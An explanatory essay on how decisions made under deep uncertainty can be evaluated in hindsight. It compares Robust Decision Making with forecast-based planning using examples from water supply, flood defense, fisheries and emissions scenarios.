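# Validating decisions made under deep uncertainty after the fact

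## How robust decision methods and forecast-based planning choose

Robust decision methods are planning techniques for long-lived choices, such as reservoirs, flood defenses or insurance laws, whose results depend on conditions that nobody can predict with confidence. An analyst simulates each candidate plan under many different sets of assumptions and looks for a plan that does acceptably under most of them. Forecast-based planning, which is older and more common, starts with a prediction and picks the best plan for it. Advocates of robust methods hold that these methods lead to better choices. This is hard to test after the fact because only one future happens and only the chosen plan is carried out. Any such test has to start from how each approach chooses a plan.

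### Deep uncertainty

Analysts built these methods for *deep uncertainty*. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, a World Bank working paper by Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014), applies the term where the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the models that relate the main forces shaping the future, the probabilities of the key variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. Any one of these is enough, so two councils that accept the same flood forecast still face deep uncertainty if they disagree about how much a mangrove forest is worth compared with a cheaper dike. Better forecasting would not end that dispute.

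The economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction in 1921 between risks that people can reliably quantify and uncertainties that they cannot. Kalra and colleagues place the chance of a car crash, for which there is ample historical data, in the first category and long-term growth of the world economy in the second. Mearns, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Climate Change Research*, likewise limit probabilities to uncertainties that people can clearly describe and quantify. Their example of deep uncertainty is the timing of an Antarctic ice sheet collapse.

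Kwakkel and Haasnoot (2019) point out in *Supporting DMDU* (decision making under deep uncertainty) that people can list plausible futures even when they cannot rank them by likelihood. Here, a *future* is one fully specified set of assumptions under which a computer model can simulate a plan, such as specific values for rainfall, demand and the price of imported water. The *scenario set* is all the futures against which analysts tested their plans. The *realized future* is what actually happened.

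### Planning from a forecast

A forecast-based planner works in two stages. The parties first agree on assumptions about present and future conditions, either a single best estimate or a probability distribution, and the planner then computes which option does best under them. Cost-benefit analysis is a familiar form. Kalra and colleagues work through the question of whether to protect New Orleans against category 5 hurricanes, the strongest class. The expected benefit B is the flood damage that the protection prevents, added up over its lifetime of T years:

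B = Σ pₙ · dₙ / (1 + δ)ⁿ, summed over the years n = 0 to T

Here pₙ is the probability of such a hurricane in year n, dₙ is the damage it would do, and δ is the discount rate, which the planner uses to reduce the value of later benefits. With a yearly probability of 1 in 500 and damage of about $25 billion at today's values, the benefit is $1.3 billion at a discount rate of 7 percent, or $6 billion at 3 percent. Engineers estimate the cost at $20 billion, so the planner rejects the project.

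That answer depends on its inputs. Climate change and sinking land could make such floods five times as likely over the century, which Kalra and colleagues say is within the range of current estimates. The benefit at 3 percent would then be $23 billion, more than the project's cost. If the planner also counted the full cost of a flood, at least $60 billion, the benefit would reach $46 billion.

Kalra and colleagues give two more examples of failed forecasts. Nearly all 1970s projections of American energy use up to 2000 were much too high, because the forecasters did not foresee the efficiency gains that followed the 1973 oil shock. Economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters gave 90% ranges for the next year's economic growth, but actual growth fell outside them in six of the eighteen years from 1993 to 2010. These hand-picked cases show that forecasts fail, but not that the plans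 built on them did worse than other plans would have done.

### Robust Decision Making, step by step

Robust Decision Making (RDM) is the best-known of the robust methods. RAND, a nonprofit American research institute, developed it and applies it to water supply, energy and coastal protection. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) describe RDM as running the usual analysis backward, starting from a plan and asking which futures would make it fail. Their fullest example is the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in Southern California. In 2005 the agency used conventional methods to write a 25-year plan. The plan called for 75 percent more groundwater use and 600 percent more recycled water, and it made no allowance for climate change. In 2007 RAND helped the agency reassess it.

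To frame the decision, managers, local constituents and analysts first discussed the agency's goals, the actions open to it and what it could not know. The analysis included six uncertain factors, including the future climate, the agency's ability to meet its own recycling and groundwater targets, and the price of imported water.

RAND then built a computer model of the region's water supply and simulated the 2005 plan in 200 futures out to 2030. The climate assumptions drew on 21 global climate models. Kalra and colleagues report that these models projected 0.1 to 2.1°C of warming for the region and changes in winter precipitation ranging from a 19 percent decrease to an 8 percent increase. For each future, the analysts recorded the cost of carrying out the plan plus the cost of any water shortages.

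The third step is to find the conditions in which a plan fails. The agency counted a future as a failure if the total cost was at least 20 percent higher than in the best-estimate future, the one planners had designed the plan for. The 2005 plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures. A statistical search of the results then found three conditions that the failures had in common: a drop in precipitation of at least 10 percent, a drop of at least 3 percent in the amount of precipitation that seeps into the region's aquifers, and a larger effect of climate on imported water than planners expected. When any one of these was missing, the plan did reasonably well.

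The plan failed in 120 of the 200 futures, but this does not mean it had a 60 percent chance of failing. Nobody had said how likely each future was, and a sample with more dry futures would have produced a higher count.

Once the analysts knew where the plan failed, they could compare fixed and adaptive alternatives. A fixed plan schedules all its actions at the start. An adaptive plan specifies some actions to take now and the conditions, or *triggers*, for taking others later. For the Inland Empire, the trigger was the gap between projected supply and demand. The agency would measure this gap every five years and take corrective action if it exceeded a preset size. Kwakkel and Haasnoot stress that planners announce such rules with the plan, so that nobody has to improvise the changes later.

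Making the 2005 plan adaptive, with the same near-term actions, cut the failures to about 30. Keeping it fixed but adding every near-term improvement on the list removed almost all the failures. But doing more at once is harder, and RAND had no good cost figures to compare with the benefits, so it ranked the options by difficulty instead. The agency chose an adaptive version with extra recycling and extra storage of water from wet years, which failed in 25 futures. In other applications, the analysts may revise a plan, retest it across the futures and look for new weak points several times until the parties accept a choice.

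All these gains come from a model in which the agency acts whenever the gap passes the trigger. A real agency may delay or no longer have the money.

*A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues, 2026) lists several other robust methods. In Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, planners map out sequences of actions and the signals for moving from one to the next. In Info-Gap decision theory, they ask how far conditions may stray from a reference case before a plan stops being good enough. Schlumberger and colleagues also find that decision-makers have been slow to use these methods in real planning, which limits the number of decisions that can be evaluated afterwards.

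### Regret and the satisficing threshold

"Does acceptably" needs a measure. McPhail, Maier and colleagues, in *Robustness Metrics*, write f(x, s) for the performance of plan x in future s, and most measures of robustness start from that quantity. *Regret* is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan for that future:

regret(x, s) = max f(x′, s) − f(x, s), with the maximum taken over all candidate plans x′

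Kalra and colleagues give the example of a local government that has three plans for managing a forested river catchment. Four experts disagree about future rainfall and timber demand, which gives four possible futures, and each plan gets a score from −4 to +4 in each future. Plan 1 scores highest if the future resembles the past. If rainfall and timber demand both rise, it scores −2 and the best plan scores 3, so its regret (the gap between the two scores) is 5. Plans 2 and 3 never have a regret above 1. A planner who forecasts that the future will resemble the past therefore chooses plan 1, and one who wants the smallest worst-case regret (the *minimax regret* rule) chooses plan 2 or 3. If the government follows the second planner, plan 1 becomes the *rival plan*, the one that the other method would have chosen from the same information. If the future then resembles the past, the rival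 plan would have scored higher, but by no more than one point.

*Satisficing* means settling for good enough. Decision-makers set a threshold t, and a plan passes in a future if f(x, s) ≥ t. (For a cost, the plan has to stay below the threshold.) Under the *domain criterion*, a common way of adding up the results, the score of a plan is the share of futures in which it passes:

share(x) = number of futures with f(x, s) ≥ t ÷ number of futures in the scenario set

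By this measure, the Inland Empire's 2005 plan passed in about 40 percent of its futures, and its replacement passed in about 87 percent. According to Kwakkel and Haasnoot, RDM analysts typically use a threshold to find where plans fail, and use regret to compare the leading candidates.

The two measures can favor different plans. A count of passes doesn't measure how badly a plan fails, so a plan with a few ruinous futures can outscore one with many near misses. Regret measures the size of the shortfall but depends on which plans are compared, since adding a plan that outperforms all the others in one future raises their regret in that future. McPhail and colleagues cite a 2015 comparison by Herman and colleagues in which the choice of measure could significantly change which plan ranked highest. A claim that one plan is more robust than another is therefore incomplete without the measure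 used. This problem is separate from the dispute over which standard should define a better choice once the future is known.

### A difference of degree

A careful forecaster can assign probabilities to several outcomes. Much of the writing on this contrast comes from people who developed or promote robust methods, and it often compares them with a simpler kind of forecast-based planning that uses one number for each unknown. Kalra and colleagues themselves describe how a New Orleans planner might give a one-third chance to hurricane risk staying as it is and a two-thirds chance to a fivefold rise by 2100. At the 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are $6 billion in the first case and $23 billion in the second, so the weighted average is about $17 billion, which is still less than the cost. The planner can also calculate how likely the fivefold rise must be to justify building, and the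 answer is above about 82 percent. RDM analysts ask much the same kind of question. Both approaches can also use the same performance measures, such as net present value.

Forecast-based planning can also produce adaptive plans. For the long-term flood defenses of the Thames estuary, British planners chose the best option under the most likely rise in sea level, repeated the cost-benefit analysis under other scenarios, and provided for a review every five to ten years. RDM also uses forecasts. The Inland Empire analysis defined failure using a best-estimate cost, and its climate futures came from models that others use for prediction.

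A dispute over terrorism insurance in the United States shows how much the results of forecast-based planning can depend on how well the analysis is done. In 2007 Congress was considering renewing a federal guarantee to insurers against losses from very large attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury concluded that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions over thousands of runs and found that renewal saved taxpayers money across a wide range of them. Lempert and colleagues observe that almost any other assumption about compensation would have reversed the two agencies' answer. The agencies could have exposed the problem with a simple *sensitivity analysis*, which means changing an input, in this case the compensation assumption, to see how far the result moves.

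The Inland Empire plan failed only when three conditions held together, so an analyst who changed one input at a time from the best estimate would have found nothing wrong. An analyst who drew all the inputs at once from a joint probability distribution could have found the weakness, but the parties would first have had to accept the distribution, because a forecaster needs agreement on likelihoods before ranking the plans. An RDM analyst postpones that question until the parties can see which likelihoods would change the choice.

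Robust decision methods and forecast-based planning do not always choose different plans. McPhail and colleagues report that when Lempert and Collins compared an optimizing, a precautionary and a robust approach in 2007, the results were similar. Kwakkel and Haasnoot cite a 2013 study by Matrosov and colleagues in which RDM and economic optimization gave different results. When both methods pick the same plan, there is no second plan to compare it with in hindsight.

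Lempert and colleagues, who advocate robust decision methods, accept that forecast-based analysis works well when predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. For other cases, Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that relying on prediction can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

### What "validated" can refer to

A claim that events have validated a robust decision may be about the model, the scenario set, the particular decision or the method that produced it. For the Inland Empire, validating the model would mean checking whether RAND's simulation, run with the actual rainfall and the prices the agency actually paid, gives roughly the costs that followed. Validating the scenario set would mean checking whether any of the 200 futures resembled what happened.

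To validate the particular decision, someone would have to show that the agency did better with its adaptive plan than it would have done with the rival plan. Validating the method would take evidence that RDM tends to pick better plans than forecast-based planning does, across many agencies and kinds of problem. These judgments can differ, because an agency can choose poorly even with an accurate model, and a sound method will sometimes produce a worse plan than a forecast that happens to be right.

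The decision and the method are the main subject here. The model and the scenario set are included because judgments about the decision and the method depend on them. Working out what the rival plan would have cost requires a model, and when a plan fails in a future that nobody tested, the failure counts against the testing as well as the plan.

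## Why a single outcome cannot settle which method chose better

When an agency carries out one plan, nobody can observe what the rival plan would have done. Even if somebody could, the comparison would cover only one of the many futures that might have happened. Supporters of the two approaches also disagree about what makes a plan better, so they can reach opposite conclusions from the same results.

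### The plan that nobody carried out

Researchers at RAND described the missing comparison before Robust Decision Making (RDM) existed. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method they developed for the US Army at the end of the Cold War, when its planners could no longer count on the Soviet Union remaining the main threat. The planner lists the assumptions behind a plan and works out which of them could fail within the planning period. The planner then chooses *signposts*, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption becoming more vulnerable, and defines actions to protect the assumptions or prepare for their failure. RDM later combined this search for weak assumptions with large numbers of computer simulations.

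Dewar and colleagues concluded that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and that watching one plan over the years cannot prove it either "unless there is a competing parallel plan." If the Army follows its plan for twenty years and does well, a plan based on trend forecasts might have done just as well for less money.

They proposed instead to test whether planners find the method useful. They counted it a success by that measure because Army planners working on doctrine and personnel had used it. But planners can like a method because it is clear or easy to defend to their superiors, and neither quality has much to do with how the plans turn out.

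Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau (2010), in *Assessing the Efficacy of Adaptive Airport Strategic Planning*, quote Dewar and colleagues on this problem and compare testing plans with testing medical treatments. In their scheme, computer experiments on plans correspond to animal studies, games with real decision-makers to laboratory experiments, and case studies of successful plans to natural experiments. They put only a question mark next to clinical trials. Doctors can give a drug to one group of patients and withhold it from a similar group. But a town builds only one set of flood defenses, and neighboring towns differ from it in ways that affect the result, so an evaluator has to model how the rival plan would have performed.

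Even a real parallel plan would help less than the wording of Dewar and colleagues suggests, as a simple example shows.

### One flood defense, one draw

Suppose that a town can build a flood defense sized for the forecast or a robust one that costs $10 million more. If the future turns out to be severe at some point in the life of the defense, the robust one prevents $200 million of damage that the cheaper one would let through. In an uneventful future, both protect the town equally well. Suppose also that everyone accepts these figures, so that nobody doubts what the rival plan would have done. If p is the chance of a severe future, the average gain from building the robust defense, in millions of dollars, is

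gain = 200p − 10

On average, the town gains 10 if the chance of a severe future is 10 percent, breaks even if it is 5 percent, and loses 6 if it is 2 percent.

Even at 10 percent, when the robust defense is worth the money, it looks like a waste nine times in ten. Its average gain of 10 comes from nine losses of 10 for every gain of 190. So even an auditor who knew exactly how both defenses would have performed would usually report that the town had overspent.

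An auditor can learn only a little from an uneventful outcome when the dispute is over whether the chance of a severe future is 2 percent or 10 percent. An uneventful outcome has a probability of 0.98 in the first case and 0.90 in the second, so it supports the lower figure by a ratio of about 1.09. Someone who began by thinking both figures equally likely would now give the lower one a 52 percent chance of being right.

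With several independent decisions of the same kind, the ratios multiply. For odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the lower figure, the number of uneventful outcomes n has to satisfy

(0.98 / 0.90)ⁿ ≥ 20, which gives n ≥ ln 20 / ln(0.98 / 0.90) ≈ 35.2

So the auditor needs 36 uneventful decisions in a row. Even if the chance of a severe outcome is 2 percent, a run that long happens slightly less than half the time. A single severe outcome favors a 10 percent chance over a 2 percent chance by 5 to 1, and it takes 19 uneventful outcomes to cancel that.

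A town could reasonably act on odds lower than 20 to 1. If its council initially considers the two figures equally likely, its average estimate is 6 percent, just enough to justify the robust defense. Six uneventful outcomes in a row would lower the estimate to 5 percent, where the two defenses are equally good. But the town builds once and sees one outcome. It could look at other towns, but neighbors on the same river share the same storms, so their outcomes aren't independent evidence.

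An evaluator can learn more from an uneventful period by looking at measurements such as the river's height, and not only at whether the town flooded. If the river came within a few centimeters of the top of the cheaper defense, that is some evidence that severe futures are not so rare, while decades of low water are evidence that they are rare.

Knowing how often severe futures occur also does not settle which method is better. The forecast-based planner in this example picked the cheaper defense because the forecast chance of a severe future was below 5 percent. If it had been 10 percent, the same planner would have built the robust defense. A severe flood may therefore be stronger evidence against this forecast than against forecasting in general.

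### Which plan did better depends on the standard

A planner could measure regret instead of money. In an uneventful future, the robust defense has a regret of 10, because the town could have saved that much by building the cheaper one, which has no regret. In a severe future, the robust defense has no regret and the cheaper one has a regret of 190, the damage of 200 minus the 10 saved. The largest regret is 10 for the robust defense and 190 for the cheaper one, so a planner who follows the minimax regret rule builds the robust defense.

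This calculation doesn't use probabilities, so the planner would make the same choice whether severe futures came once in ten times or once in ten thousand. By this standard, even a thousand uneventful outcomes can't count against the robust defense. Only a change in the figures could, for example if the extra cost turned out to be more than $100 million, half of the damage prevented. A planner who compared average costs and put the chance of a severe future at 2 percent would pay at most $4 million extra.

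A satisficing threshold can give another answer. Suppose the council will accept up to $50 million in extra cost and flood damage combined. The robust defense passes in both futures, and the cheaper one fails only in the severe future. If the limit is $5 million, the robust defense fails in both futures because its extra cost alone exceeds the limit.

| Standard (amounts in millions of dollars) | After an uneventful future | After a severe future |
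|---|---|---|
| Cost and damage in the realized future | Cheaper defense better by 10 | Robust defense better by 190 |
| Limit of 50 on cost and damage | Both pass | Only the robust defense passes |
| Limit of 5 on cost and damage | Only the cheaper defense passes | Neither passes |
| Largest regret across both futures | Robust defense better, 10 against 190 | Robust defense better, 10 against 190 |
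| Average cost, 2 percent chance of a severe future | Cheaper defense better by 6 | Cheaper defense better by 6 |
| Average cost, 10 percent chance of a severe future | Robust defense better by 10 | Robust defense better by 10 |

A planner can calculate maximum regret and average cost before the outcome is known, so the outcome doesn't change them. Anyone who wants the outcome to count has to choose a standard that depends on it, and should do so in advance. Otherwise a supporter of the robust defense can judge it by the outcome if a flood comes and switch to maximum regret if none does.

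### A claim about results and a rule for choosing

People who recommend robust methods may mean that these methods lead to better results, or that using them is reasonable when nobody knows the odds. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) distinguish these two claims in *Tough enough?*, which examines *robust satisficing*, the rule of choosing the plan that does acceptably across the widest range of possibilities.

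Evidence could disprove the claim that robust methods lead to better results. Mogensen and Thorstad quote Lempert and three co-authors, who wrote in 2006 that the claim that robust decision making (RDM) improves decisions "must be empirically tested." Mogensen and Thorstad argue that hardly any evidence on this exists, because the tools are recent and the decisions they are interested in play out over very long periods.

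Mogensen and Thorstad consider two arguments for robust decision making (RDM). The first is that forecasting has a poor record under deep uncertainty. But this would support any alternative to forecasting, even one nobody has invented yet, as much as it supports RDM. The second is that RDM suits what researchers know about human psychology and the problems planners face. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that if people knew what kind of method works over such long periods, they would not be deeply uncertain. They leave open the possibility of indirect evidence.

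The case for a rule about what is reasonable doesn't depend on its track record. Here, the argument is that the best plan under someone's best-guess probabilities could be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. The philosopher John Broome takes the opposite view in his work on climate policy, advising people to make the best estimates they can and maximize expected value. Whether a single flood occurs would not settle this disagreement.

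Arguments can still count against the rule, and Mogensen and Thorstad raise a serious one. To say that a plan does acceptably in most futures, an analyst has to count the futures, and counting them equally looks much like treating them as equally probable. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta similarly noticed in 1972 that their own measure of robustness ranked options exactly as a planner would by giving every possibility the same probability and scoring each result as 1 if acceptable and 0 if not.

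With two defenses and two futures, as in the flood example, minimax regret always picks the same defense as a comparison of average costs that gives the severe future a 50 percent chance. Anyone who cares about average costs can object that 50 percent is far too high if severe futures are rare. A supporter of minimax regret will answer that the rule doesn't use probabilities.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer supporters of robust satisficing a partial defense. An analyst can test a plan against many probability distributions instead of many futures. If the evidence doesn't make any one distribution correct, then weighting the distributions is not the same as saying how likely each is to be true. They are unsure how convincing this is, and they point out that it doesn't help when the analyst counts futures, as RDM analysts usually do, because exactly one future will happen.

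Mogensen and Thorstad's other main criticism is that regret depends on which plans are compared, which matters for judgments made in hindsight. Suppose that after the town has built its robust defense, an engineer shows that a movable barrier costing only $2 million more than the cheaper defense would have given the same protection. In a severe future, the regret of the robust defense rises from 0 to 8, although the town is just as well protected as before. They compare this to an election in which a new candidate changes which of the existing candidates wins. They prefer a fixed threshold, which doesn't depend on what else was available. They add that even a catastrophe would involve no regret if it was unavoidable.

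Lempert, Popper and Bankes defended the use of regret in 2003 by arguing that leaders want strategies that will not look foolish in retrospect. Many leaders do want that, but how foolish a strategy looks in retrospect depends partly on how inventive its critics are.

It may also be unclear which plan a robust method chose. Helgeson observes in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (2018) that many of these methods have no discernible rule for picking the best plan. They mostly help people set up the decision by coming up with plans to compare and finding which differences between futures matter. Lempert and his co-authors wrote in 2006 that RDM does not determine the best strategy and leaves decision-makers to weigh a small number of trade-offs.

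If a robust analysis had led the town to think of the movable barrier, a forecast-based planner would have chosen it too, because even at a 2 percent chance of a severe future, it prevents an average of $4 million in damage and costs $2 million. The town would owe its good result to the search for plans rather than the rule for choosing among them, but the outcome alone couldn't show this.

Helgeson also finds that the reasons people give for using these tools mix standards of rationality with practical matters such as computing requirements, analysts' time and the cognitive limits of decision-makers. He calls for closer scrutiny of those reasons. A method that saves an agency a year of argument may be worth using for that alone, but saving time is a different benefit from choosing a better plan.

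### Judging the decision by how people made it

Because one outcome carries so little information, many decision analysts judge a decision by what the decision-makers knew and how they used it. They associate the distinction between good decisions and good outcomes with Ronald Howard, whom *Engineering Good Decisions* (Matheson, 2026) describes as a founder of decision analysis. GDRC's *A Lexicon of Decision Making* illustrates the distinction with a person who wins the lottery. Winning is a good outcome, but it doesn't make buying the ticket a good decision.

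The idea is much older than decision analysis. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, quote a complaint from a French logic textbook of 1662 that people blame those who acted wisely for harm caused by chance. They ran five experiments to test whether people do this even when they know everything the decision-maker knew.

In the first study, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. Across all the matched cases, the average difference was 0.70.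 When Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account, seven said no, although all seven had done so.

Another experiment is closer to the problem of the rival plan because its 40 participants learned the result of the option not chosen. They read about a man who could take $200 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $300, and they rated his choice from −30 to 30. When he took the gamble, they rated the decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the certain $200, they rated it 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. So when people knew what the rejected option would have produced, they judged the decision by that luck too. A reviewer who learns that the town's cheaper defense would have been enough is in a similar position.

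People also put more trust in a decision maker who had been lucky. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students whether they would let a classmate choose between two decks of cards for them, with $20 for each red card. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. After two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate decide and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet switching made more sense after a loss, since drawing a black card is a reason to think that the unknown deck contains more black cards.

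These were small studies of American students, but the main result has been replicated. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most of these participants thought the outcome should count, so some may have been applying a standard they believed in. But the 44 who thought it should not count also gave higher ratings after a success, with an average of 1.71 compared with 0.96 after a failure.

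None of these people were engineers or auditors reviewing public works. If such reviewers react the same way, they will usually judge the robust defense too harshly, because most futures don't include a severe flood, but after a severe flood they will be too harsh on whoever trusted the forecast.

Judging by process avoids this mistake but doesn't provide a neutral way to compare the two methods. The psychologist Ward Edwards, whom Baron and Hershey also quote, called every real decision a bet and said people should judge it by the stakes and the odds. In the flood example, the parties disagree about the odds. A forecaster will ask whether the council used the best available estimate of the chance of a severe future, and an RDM analyst will ask whether it tested the plan against futures that were unlikely under that estimate. Each can conclude that their own side followed a good process.

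A process standard also needs some link to results. An agency could hold every workshop, run every simulation and record every assumption, yet still choose worse plans than it would have chosen using a simple forecast. If no results could ever reveal this, calling the process good means only that the agency followed the steps.

Baron and Hershey themselves accept two ways of learning from outcomes. When outsiders don't know what the decision-makers knew, a disaster is a reasonable first sign that someone decided badly, which is why governments set up inquiries after accidents. Outcomes can also teach people about probabilities over a series of similar decisions, just as repeated draws from an unknown deck reveal its mix of cards. Deep uncertainty is more like drawing from that unknown deck, so outcomes do provide information about the probabilities. The flood calculation shows how slowly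 that information builds up when severe futures are rare.

To judge a method, an evaluator therefore has to look at many decisions, or at parts of a single decision that can be checked separately, such as whether the analysts had tested anything like the future that occurred. Mogensen and Thorstad's doubts about evidence apply most strongly to policies whose effects last for centuries, but the Inland Empire agency's 2005 plan runs only to 2030, and most of that period has already passed.

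## Checking whether the realized future was among those tested

The scenario set is the easiest part of a robust analysis to check afterwards. Analysts record it when they make the decision, so years later someone can compare it with what happened, without needing a rival plan or an estimate of what would have happened under one. The comparison can reveal that the analysts overlooked something, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they chose the better plan.

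### How to run the check

An evaluator first chooses which variables to compare. For the Inland Empire, these could be model inputs, such as rainfall and the price of imported water, or results, such as total cost. In *Energy scenario choices*, Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues reviewed both in old British energy scenarios. They also asked whether someone writing the scenarios with hindsight would vary the same factors. A scenario set can cover every plausible oil price and still leave out a change in how the government runs the electricity industry.

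Checking variables one at a time can miss a combination that nobody tested. If an evaluator divides the range of each of the six Inland Empire factors into thirds, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and RAND's 200 futures can cover at most 27 percent of them. Every factor could therefore fall within its tested range even though RAND never simulated that combination. This may not matter if the plan performs much the same in neighboring futures, which the evaluator has to check.

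Checking each variable separately can also raise false alarms. Suppose an analyst sets ranges for ten independent variables, and each range has a 95 percent chance of containing the outcome. The chance that all ten outcomes fall inside their ranges is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. So even if every range is set correctly, at least one outcome will fall outside its range about 40 percent of the time.

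The evaluator should also set the dates of the check in advance, because a variable can leave the tested range for a few years and then return. Somebody has to decide what counts as a miss. The people who built the scenario set know it best, but they have a reason to conclude that it covered what happened.

A realized future outside the tested set is usually stronger evidence about the quality of the analysis than one inside it. Suppose that careful analysts' scenario sets contain the realized future 95 percent of the time and careless analysts' sets contain it 80 percent of the time. A future outside the set then favors carelessness by 4 to 1 (0.20 / 0.05), while a future inside it favors care by only about 1.2 to 1 (0.95 / 0.80). Analysts can also guarantee that the set contains the realized future by making the ranges very wide. RDM analysts usually attach no probabilities to their futures,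 so an evaluator can't say how often the realized future should fall inside the set.

### Southern bluefin tuna

Some fisheries scientists check this every year. In these fisheries, managers set catches with a *management procedure*, a fixed rule that turns monitoring data into a catch limit. Before managers adopt the rule, scientists test it on many simulated fish populations, called *operating models*. They also agree on what to do in *exceptional circumstances*. *Exceptional circumstances*, a glossary entry from the seafood sustainability foundation ISSF, defines these mainly as monitoring data outside the range the simulations covered.

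The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) manages a stock whose capacity to reproduce had fallen to 10 percent of its original level by 2009. In 2019, the Commission adopted its current rule, the Cape Town Procedure, which aims for a 50 percent chance of rebuilding the stock to 30 percent of the original level by 2035. The rule uses three kinds of data: the number of two-year-old fish, which scientists estimate by genetic tagging; the number of adults, which they estimate by finding close relatives among tissue samples; and the catch rate of Japanese longline vessels.

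CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure* set the range for each kind of data at the 95 percent interval from the 2019 simulations. A scientific committee reviews the data every year, assesses the whole stock every three years and reviews the rule every six. According to CCSBT, participants in a 2005 workshop thought it was impossible to define exceptional circumstances firmly and put more weight on a clear process for deciding.

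A breach doesn't change the catch limit automatically. The committee considers how far the data are out of range and what harm could follow. If the limit looks too high, the committee can treat the rule's figure as a maximum and recommend a cut, using an urgent new assessment to decide how large the cut should be. In milder cases, it can ask for more data or a review of the rule. The Commission makes the final decision. In 2012, a very low reading from an aerial survey fell on the border of the simulated range. The committee left the limit alone because simulations had shown that the rule then in force could cope with low numbers of young fish.

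In 2025, two teams disagreed about whether the Japanese catch rate for 2024 was an exceptional circumstance. Takahashi and Itoh (2025), in *A Check of Operating Model Predictions*, wrote that it "barely lies within" the predicted range and saw no exceptional circumstances. Preece, Davies and Hillary (2025), in *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances*, regarded the same value "as, or on the edge of" an exceptional circumstance. The rate was the highest since the series began in 1969. Japanese vessels now fish in fewer places, and the statistical model had estimated high catch rates for areas where nobody had fished.

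Both teams advised against changing the catch limit. But the catch-rate series, whose doubtful reading nearly set off the alarm, was also the main reason the rule recommended raising the limit from 20,647 to 23,647 tonnes, the largest increase it allows.

The committee did declare exceptional circumstances that year, but for another reason. CCSBT's *Chairman's report of the Thirtieth Meeting of the Extended Scientific Committee* (2025) explains that budget constraints had led the Commission to alter the genetic tagging program. If the changes continued, scientists would have to test the rule again with the new data. The committee kept its recommended limits.

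In 2026, the committee agreed that the catch rate for 2025 was high enough to count as exceptional. According to CCSBT, the committee judged the risk to the stock to be low and again left the catch limit at 23,647 tonnes. A new assessment put the stock at 28 percent of its original level, with a range of 21 to 37 percent, and projected that it would meet the rebuilding target by 2028. The exceptional catch rate revealed a gap in the simulations, or possibly a fault in the index. Scientists had already traced one suspiciously high value to the way their statistical model filled in missing data.

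Even here, the check was less straightforward than the rules suggest. Takahashi and Itoh could not retrieve the simulated data on related fish from 2019, so they used simulations from a 2023 version of the models, which scientists had updated with later data. The catch-rate predictions from 2019 were for an older index that the committee replaced in 2022. Takahashi and Itoh also noted that survey results for one-year-old fish had stayed low while longline catch rates were high. Checking each series separately can't show whether any simulated future had both.

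None of this compares the rule with another way of setting catches. That comparison requires evidence on how fisheries with tested rules have fared as a group.

### Emissions scenarios

Long-range energy and climate scenarios rarely come with such a procedure, so researchers have had to check them years later. In *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions*, Pedersen, Santos and colleagues (2021) compared the four main sets of scenarios behind the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) with actual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry up to 2018 and actual energy use up to 2017.

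| Scenario set | Actual global emissions | Yearly growth in non-fossil energy: scenarios | Yearly growth in non-fossil energy: actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Above the range after 2000 | Not compared | Not compared |
| 1992 | Inside the range | 2.8 to 4.9 percent | 1.7 percent |
| 2000 | Inside the range | 1.7 to 3.9 percent | 1.7 percent |
| Shared Socioeconomic Pathways | Inside the range | 0.8 to 2.7 percent | 1.8 percent |

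The 1990 set contained only four scenarios, none with high emissions. Even so, the actual growth rate was only slightly above their range. Emissions grew by about 1.8 percent a year from 1985 to 2020, compared with 1.7 percent in the highest scenario.

Actual global emissions fell within the ranges of the three later sets, but partly because errors canceled out. In the 1992 and 2000 sets, emissions outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, grew more slowly than they actually did. Emissions in OECD countries followed the low end of the 1992 range and fell below the ranges of the two sets that followed. Non-fossil energy grew much faster in the 1992 set than it did in reality. Pedersen and colleagues caution that models can be right for the wrong reasons. The 1992 set would have given a government a usable range for planning for total warming, but not for planning investment in nuclear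 or renewable energy.

The result of the check depends heavily on its date. Emissions grew quickly from 1999 to 2012, and several researchers argued at the time that the scenarios were too low. Emissions growth slowed after 2012 and returned to the center of the ranges. Even in the same year, the result can depend on the variable. The supporting material for *Target atmospheric CO2* (2008) put the growth of fossil fuel emissions close to that in the highest IPCC scenario, but the rise of carbon dioxide in the air near the middle of the scenarios.

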